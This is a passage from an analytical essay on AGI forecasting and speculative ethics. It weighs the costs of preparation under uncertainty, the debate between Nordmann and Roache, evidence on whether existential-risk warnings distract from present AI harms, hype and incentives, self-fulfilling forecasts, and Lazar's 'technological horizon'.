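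Knowing where the disagreement lies doesn't always reduce it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. They suggest that the field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence. More data may not settle such disputes. But someone who knows that an opponent's forecast assumes experiments can be run quickly can at least ask an experimenter about it, which is more productive than arguing about the year.

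### Decisions that don't need an exact forecast

People can sometimes act on a speculation without agreeing how likely it is, as with the $1 billion precaution discussed earlier. Suppose AGI might cause a loss of 100 units, and preparation that costs 1 unit would cut the loss by a fifth. If *p* is the probability of the loss, the preparation saves 20*p* units on average, which is more than it costs whenever *p* is above 5%. Irene thinks the probability is 10% and Jonas thinks it is 50%, so both should pay for the preparation.

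Their disagreement matters if there is also a larger programme that costs 8 and cuts the loss by two fifths, and they can choose only one programme. The table shows the average gain after subtracting the cost.

| Probability of the loss | Small preparation | Large programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Irene) | 1 | −4 |
| 50% (Jonas) | 9 | 12 |

The large programme is worth its cost only above 20%, and it is better than the small one only above 35%. Irene should choose the small programme and Jonas the large one, so they now have good reason to argue about the number.

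They may also be arguing about the wrong number. The case for the small preparation assumes that it cuts the loss by a fifth. If it cuts the loss by only a fiftieth, it saves 2*p* and is worth making only if the probability is above 50%. Nobody has prepared for AGI and seen the result, so the estimate of a fifth is as speculative as the probabilities of 10% and 50%.

The date can matter even to people who agree that AGI will come. Suppose a safety team costs 1 unit a year until AGI arrives, then prevents a loss of 20 units. If AGI comes in four years, the team saves 16 units more than it costs. If AGI comes in 24 years, the team costs 4 units more than it saves, and hiring it later would have been better.

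Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat AGI forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around." They want officials to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, as defence planners do. They recommend starting with measures that would be worth having on any timeline, such as technical experts in government and the ability to test AI systems. Other policies depend on the date. Strict near-term safety rules make sense if AGI is close, but if it is far away, it makes sense to wait and see how AI affects jobs. They ask officials to say openly which timeline they are assuming.

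This is sensible, but officials still need probabilities because they can't prepare for every plausible disaster. Even calling a scenario plausible implies a rough minimum probability. People often argue that preparing too little for AGI would be far worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues recognize that, taken to extremes, this argument could justify almost any amount of spending. That money would then be unavailable for present problems. Badly designed rules could also favour large companies over small ones, or discourage useful research without anyone knowing what was lost.

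Planning for a scenario also helps only if someone acts when it starts to come true. AI systems have already passed professional exams and solved benchmarks that researchers had expected to stay hard for years, and Sarma and colleagues note that no single achievement dramatically changed policy. They are therefore wary of "trip wires" that would trigger a response automatically, and prefer that officials keep reassessing the evidence. Reassessment is more flexible, but it also makes it easier to do nothing.

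They also say that the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 is "of limited operational consequence", but that can't be true of every preparation. By their own account, expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work, and on the shortest timelines many of the measures they recommend might not be ready in time. A government that starts now and needs two years to build a team for testing AI systems will have one if AGI arrives in 2030 but not if it arrives in 2027.

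## Does speculation about AI mislead or do harm?

Preparing for AGI takes money and attention that could have gone to other things. If the forecasts behind it are badly wrong, the speculation may have done more harm than good, even if it also taught people something. Philosophers argued about this problem in the 2000s, when the speculation was mostly about nanotechnology, and critics of AI forecasting have since raised many of the same objections.

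### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann objected to a pattern he found in ethical debates about human enhancement. A writer begins with a remote possibility, such as a cure for ageing, then drops the "if" and ends with a consequence that demands action now. For example, if people could become immortal, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment is tantamount to murder. Without the "if", the argument implies that anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder, however unlikely success may be.

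Nordmann thought this did harm because "ethical concern is a scarce resource". Ethicists were debating machines that would read people's thoughts when they could have been discussing deep-brain stimulation, which was already altering patients' movements and moods. He contrasted this with climate change, where people first checked that the warming was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

One of the claims Nordmann criticised was about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating a lack of certainty as enough reason to take something seriously. That would be a bad argument, since nobody can be certain that ageing won't be cured by 2050 either. But the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance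 of arriving by 2047, so the possibility Bostrom raised deserved more attention than Nordmann allowed.

Nordmann also objected to a workshop's suggestion that devices for paralysed people might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. The workshop had noted that the devices could transmit 40 bits a minute, up from 2 in 2002. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from spelling out words by concentration to communicating thoughts. By 2023, researchers had brain implants that turned a paralysed person's attempts to speak into text at about 60 to 80 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The workshop's date was too early, and Nordmann was right that the devices don't read thoughts, but they came much closer to natural speech than his objection suggested.

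The philosopher Rebecca Roache argued in a reply to Nordmann that it matters less whether a question is speculative than how much good it would do to think about it. In Roache's view, an unlikely disaster can deserve attention if it would be bad enough, and ethicists who avoid speculation leave scientists without guidance. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) cites Roache among those who want ethicists to reflect on profound changes as early as possible. Nordmann and Rip object that people who argue for early reflection overlook the more pressing work an ethicist could do instead of working on thought-reading.

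Both sides can be right if each additional person working on a question adds less than the one before. Suppose there are 100 ethicists, and the value of assigning *n* of them to a question is proportional to √*n*. Suppose also that a present problem matters five times as much as a remote one, after allowing for the remote one's low probability. The best division then puts about 96 on the present problem and four on the remote one. Nordmann would be right to object if forty were working on the remote problem, and Roache would be right to object if nobody were working on it.

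Grunwald, a German philosopher who specializes in assessing new technologies, accepts speculation as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. He calls it "explorative philosophy" and denies that it is applied ethics, which should at least warn readers not to treat it as advice. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, argues that Nordmann has too narrow an idea of what people do when they discuss the future. Some try to predict it, but others explore several possibilities or examine the assumptions behind someone else's vision. This defence works for scenarios presented without any claim about how likely they are, but not for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because those are predictions.

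Those forecasters have a different defence, which is that stating a probability makes clear that the event may not happen. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, her readers know how much weight to give her claims about what would follow. But readers can leave out the number, just as they can quote the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 without its condition.

Early speculation can also be useful when its dates are wrong. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, give the example of genetic medicine. In 1999 Francis Collins, a leader of the Human Genome Project, imagined a 23-year-old in 2010 whose doctor would use a battery of genetic tests to prescribe preventive drugs. Medicine had not got that far by 2010, but the project had set aside 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, including how employers and health insurers might use genetic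 information. King and colleagues think this helped people write suitable guidelines and laws in advance.

### Distraction from present harms

A common objection to talk of superintelligence and extinction is that it draws attention away from harms AI is causing now, such as discrimination and misinformation. The objection holds only if attention is limited, dramatic forecasts attract a lot of it, and they take it from present harms rather than from something unrelated. The third condition is the hardest to establish, and people on both sides have mostly asserted or denied it without evidence. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* makes a similar complaint about neuroethics, finding that speculative scenarios have taken up much of the field's attention.

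*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, on whether warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about AI's immediate harms. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

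The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that Hoes called the existential risks "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. Any bias she had was probably against her own finding.

This study was large enough for its failure to find an effect to be informative. If the three experiments were of equal size and each divided its participants into four groups, each group had 900 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in concern of about 0.13 standard deviations. A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed, and might add up over months of headlines.

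The bigger limitation is that the experiments measured what people think after reading a story about extinction, not whether that story replaced one about bias. A survey participant can say she is very worried about both extinction and biased algorithms, but a regulator with twenty inspectors can't assign all of them to both problems, and an editor can't give the whole front page to both. Hoes is suitably careful in the University of Zurich's press release, where she says only that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

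Officials can respond quickly to dramatic warnings. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by many prominent people. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded within two weeks with proposals for governing AI. They complain that he presented the warning as the view of experts in general, when experts disagree about whether AI will transform society at all. The episode shows that the statement got his attention, but not that he neglected anything as a result.

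Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to engage the public in governing AI, report that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilization. They find that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction probably doesn't distract most people for long, but it also isn't producing the mobilization that many of its proponents want.

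Attention to one present issue can also crowd out others. King and colleagues observe that ethicists who wrote about stem cells concentrated on the moral status of embryos and neglected informed consent, the exploitation of women and the ownership of cell lines. That debate wasn't speculative, since researchers were already destroying embryos. King and colleagues also think the "grey goo" scenario probably drew attention away from more useful questions, such as whether nanomaterials are toxic, but they don't measure this.

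In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar calls the distraction argument "wrong on every level", but also says that whether advocacy for one cause takes attention from another is an empirical question. The second remark is better, since the survey experiments count against distraction among the public, but hardly anything is known about the people who allocate grants, staff and parliamentary time. Critics could make a stronger case by showing that money or staff moved from present harms to speculative ones.

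### Hype and self-interest

Critics of a technology can spread hype about it, just as its promoters can. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype". The critic believes a company's boasts and condemns what would follow if they were true. Lazar mentions the idea and describes several warnings that seem to fit it. For example, the writer Shoshana Zuboff feared that technology companies would control people like marionettes, but research has found that targeted advertising has modest effects, if any. Lazar thinks she trusted the people selling the advertisements too much. Someone who warns that a company's next model could take over the world may be making the same mistake, and may also be helping the company attract investors.

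Many people suspect that the warnings serve that purpose. An article in The Wire asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the call to focus on its existential risk. One reason it gives is that pointing to a hypothetical threat requires less sacrifice from them than dealing with harms that AI already causes. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accuses some chief executives of wanting regulation that would protect them from start-ups. As an investor in AI, he has his own interest in avoiding regulation.

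If the same warning can be explained both as a way to avoid rules and as a way to obtain them, we learn little from the motive about whether the warning is true. A statement is still weaker evidence when the speaker has an interest in making it. Suppose AGI is either near or far away, and an executive who wants to attract investors would say it is near 90% of the time if it is near and 70% of the time if it is far away. His saying so raises the odds that it is near by a factor of only about 1.3. If he says AGI is far away, against his own interest, the odds that it is far away triple, because he would say that 30% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. But his saying that AGI is near is no reason here to conclude that it is far away. By Todd's count, company leaders have recently been slightly too optimistic about AI progress, while superforecasters underestimated it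 by more.

People with no shares in an AI company can still gain from bold claims. An author who predicts upheaval gets more readers, invitations and donations than one who expects little change. Nordmann and Rip saw something similar in nanotechnology, where funders wanted ethics research and ethicists responded with an oversupply of speculation. They found that people had little incentive to check the claims or hold anyone accountable for them. AI forecasting is somewhat more accountable, because several forecasters now publish their own failed predictions.

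Sceptics have incentives too. They sell books and newsletters, and journalists who want a balanced article need someone to say the optimists are wrong. A sceptic who predicts every January that AGI won't arrive that year will be right every year but one, so he can build an excellent record without knowing anything about AI. Researchers who study present harms may compete for grants with those who study future ones. People whose skills would lose value if AI succeeded have reason to hope it won't.

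According to Fisher and Severini, Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in temperament, and that he worries about extinction because he is "mildly depressed". If temperament and money can explain what everyone believes, an outsider can't use them to decide whom to believe. The forecasters' records and the reasons they give are a better guide.

To reduce the problem, Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting organisations be independent of the companies whose futures they predict, and that outsiders test influential forecasting models as thoroughly as they test climate models. Independent forecasters may have less information, though, because outsiders such as METR can study a company's unreleased AI models only with the company's permission.

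### Forecasts that change the outcome

Moore's law began as an observation that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals, and it then became a target. Chip designers planned products for chips that didn't exist yet, and suppliers whose equipment wasn't ready on time risked losing customers, so the whole industry worked towards the same dates. Nordmann says that Moore's law stayed roughly true for some decades because the industry used it as a roadmap. He objects to people who treat it as a law of nature that applies to every technology.

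Forecasts of AGI could bring AGI closer in a similar way. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to get there first. Suppose a company thinks being first would be worth $1 trillion. If it estimates that a big research programme has a 1% chance of getting it there first, the programme is worth up to $10 billion. If a persuasive forecast raises that estimate to 20%, the figure rises to $200 billion. Whether the extra money makes the forecast come true depends on what AGI requires. Chipmakers usually had a good idea of what the next generation of chips would take. If AGI depends on a discovery that money can't reliably buy, the forecast could be wrong even if the company spends the full $200 billion.

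*Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures* (Grunwald, 2017) argues that stories about a new technology's future affect how people see it from the start. These stories can influence research funding and public acceptance, and may fulfill or defeat themselves. Grunwald therefore wants the people who tell them to take responsibility for their effects now. He quotes another writer who compares forecasters to people who make promises. The comparison fits OpenAI better than it fits an academic who has no influence over when AGI arrives, because OpenAI is itself working toward its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

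A forecast that influences events can still be accurate. Suppose forecasters announce that AGI is *F* years away, and investors' reactions make the actual wait 6 + 0.4*F* years. An announcement of 20 years leads to a wait of 14, and an announcement of five leads to a wait of eight, but an announcement of ten is correct. The same can happen when a forecast prompts caution. If governments react to an early date by slowing AI down, so that the wait is 18 − 0.5*F* years, an announcement of four years leads to a wait of 16, but an announcement of 12 is correct. Such forecasts are hard to find because nobody knows how investors and governments will react.

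A warning can also look false because people listened to it. Lazar gives the example of machine learning used in decisions about people. Researchers showed early on that careless use would lead to discrimination, proposed ways to reduce it and argued against using systems that nobody could fix. He says the harm has been less severe than a reader of that research might have feared, and he gives the researchers much of the credit. This is plausible, because they identified specific faults that developers could correct. But Lazar doesn't compare companies that listened with companies that didn't, so some of the feared harm might not have happened even without the warnings.

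This defence is easy to abuse, since anyone whose predicted disaster fails to arrive can say that the warning worked. Suppose Karla says an AI system has a 50% chance of causing a certain harm if its developers do nothing and a 10% chance if they take precautions, while Leo says the chance is 5% either way. If the developers take precautions and no harm occurs, the outcome barely helps anyone choose between the two forecasts, because Karla gave it a 90% chance and Leo 95%. If the developers do nothing and no harm occurs, the outcome favours Leo's forecast by a factor of 1.9.

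So at best, a heeded warning counts neither for nor against Karla. Even then, she must have published both probabilities beforehand, and the developers must have taken the precautions she had in mind before the harm was due. Elon Musk can't use this defence for his prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, because nobody held AI back that year because of it. The *AI 2027* team's latest forecast of a superhuman AI researcher is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing progress. If nobody does and no such system appears by the forecast date, the team won't be able to use this defence either.

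Warnings can also do damage when people take them seriously. In 2004 Eric Drexler said that fears of grey goo were interfering with nanotechnology research. "Researchers resent it and I want to clean up the mess," he said, as quoted by King and colleagues.

### Determinism and the technological horizon

Early in the twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and concluded that technological progress was accelerating. He later extended this idea to human thought. Fisher and Severini report his prediction that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. They present Adams as a forerunner of people who think radical technological transformation is inevitable, and contrast this view with the more modest one that it is likely. Most of the forecasters discussed so far hold the more modest view, since they give AGI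 a probability and a range of dates.

Someone can avoid confident claims about when AGI will arrive and still assume that the technology alone will determine its effects. Lazar finds this determinism in much of the theory of existential risk, where some people say that superintelligent AI would end human life whatever the world was like when it arrived. He also finds it in milder predictions. Some writers expected social media to trap everyone in filter bubbles, and others expected AI-generated content to destroy democratic institutions by itself. The people who made these predictions focused on what the technology could do and paid too little attention to how people and institutions would respond.

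Lazar's remedy is to stay within the "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and society. He recommends that researchers imagine a plausible extension of an existing system in roughly the present world, with its companies, laws and habits. They then look for features of the system that make particular harms or benefits more likely, without trying to predict the overall outcome. For example, AI agents that carry out long tasks would enter an economy in which a few large platforms already have great power. Lazar expects these agents to concentrate power further, but he presents this as a tendency that people could counteract.

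He claims that conditional projections of this kind "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype". Nordmann's essay is a good reason to doubt that, because Nordmann argues that people who start with a conditional forget the condition.

The rule is hard to apply to transformative AI. Lazar defines it as AI that would rapidly change nearly every sector of society and have abilities that are hard to anticipate. He compares predicting the results of unlimited scientific progress to predicting what someone would do with infinite wishes from a genie. But he suspects that transformative AI is within the horizon. He sees a real chance that it will arrive within a decade. If it does, it would probably resemble today's systems in design, come from today's leading companies and enter a society much like the present one.

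That argument only covers transformative AI that arrives soon. If it takes fifty years, none of the three similarities is safe to assume. Even if it comes soon, society would stay the same only until it arrived, and most people want to know what happens afterwards. Lazar sees this problem and suggests some less ambitious projects. One is to ask whether a company's stated vision is acceptable. If a company says it will build safe superintelligence, for instance, people can ask now how the public would keep democratic control of it. Another is to find assumptions that transformative AI would undermine, such as the one in most political theories that people are roughly equal in ability and depend on one another.

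In August 2021, the rule's result would have depended on whether an ethicist judged future systems by their expected abilities or by their design. Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated the next year's progress in mathematics, so an ethicist who asked them for a plausible extension would have been misled. Lazar recalls that even in mid-2022 many people thought real competence in language would require AGI. By those expectations, a chatbot that could converse about nearly anything and write software was beyond the horizon, only a year or two before millions of people were using one. Its design was well within the horizon, though, because it was a larger and better-trained model of the same type as GPT-3, which already existed.

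The rule therefore leads to opposite conclusions depending on what "plausible extension" means. "What 2026 Looks Like", which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that same month, extended the existing designs and got a good deal right. He overestimated AI propaganda partly because he misjudged how people would respond, which is what Lazar wants forecasters to study.

Lazar argues from similarity of design that transformative AI is within the horizon. He says it will probably resemble today's systems at least as much as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 resembles GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. But someone who understood GPT-2 perfectly in 2019 could not have listed what R1 would be able to do six years later. A safer way to apply his rule is to consider several levels of ability, as he does for AI agents. Agents might stay unreliable for years, match a competent person at a computer, or surpass people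 at everything, and an ethicist can work out some of the consequences of each without knowing which will happen.
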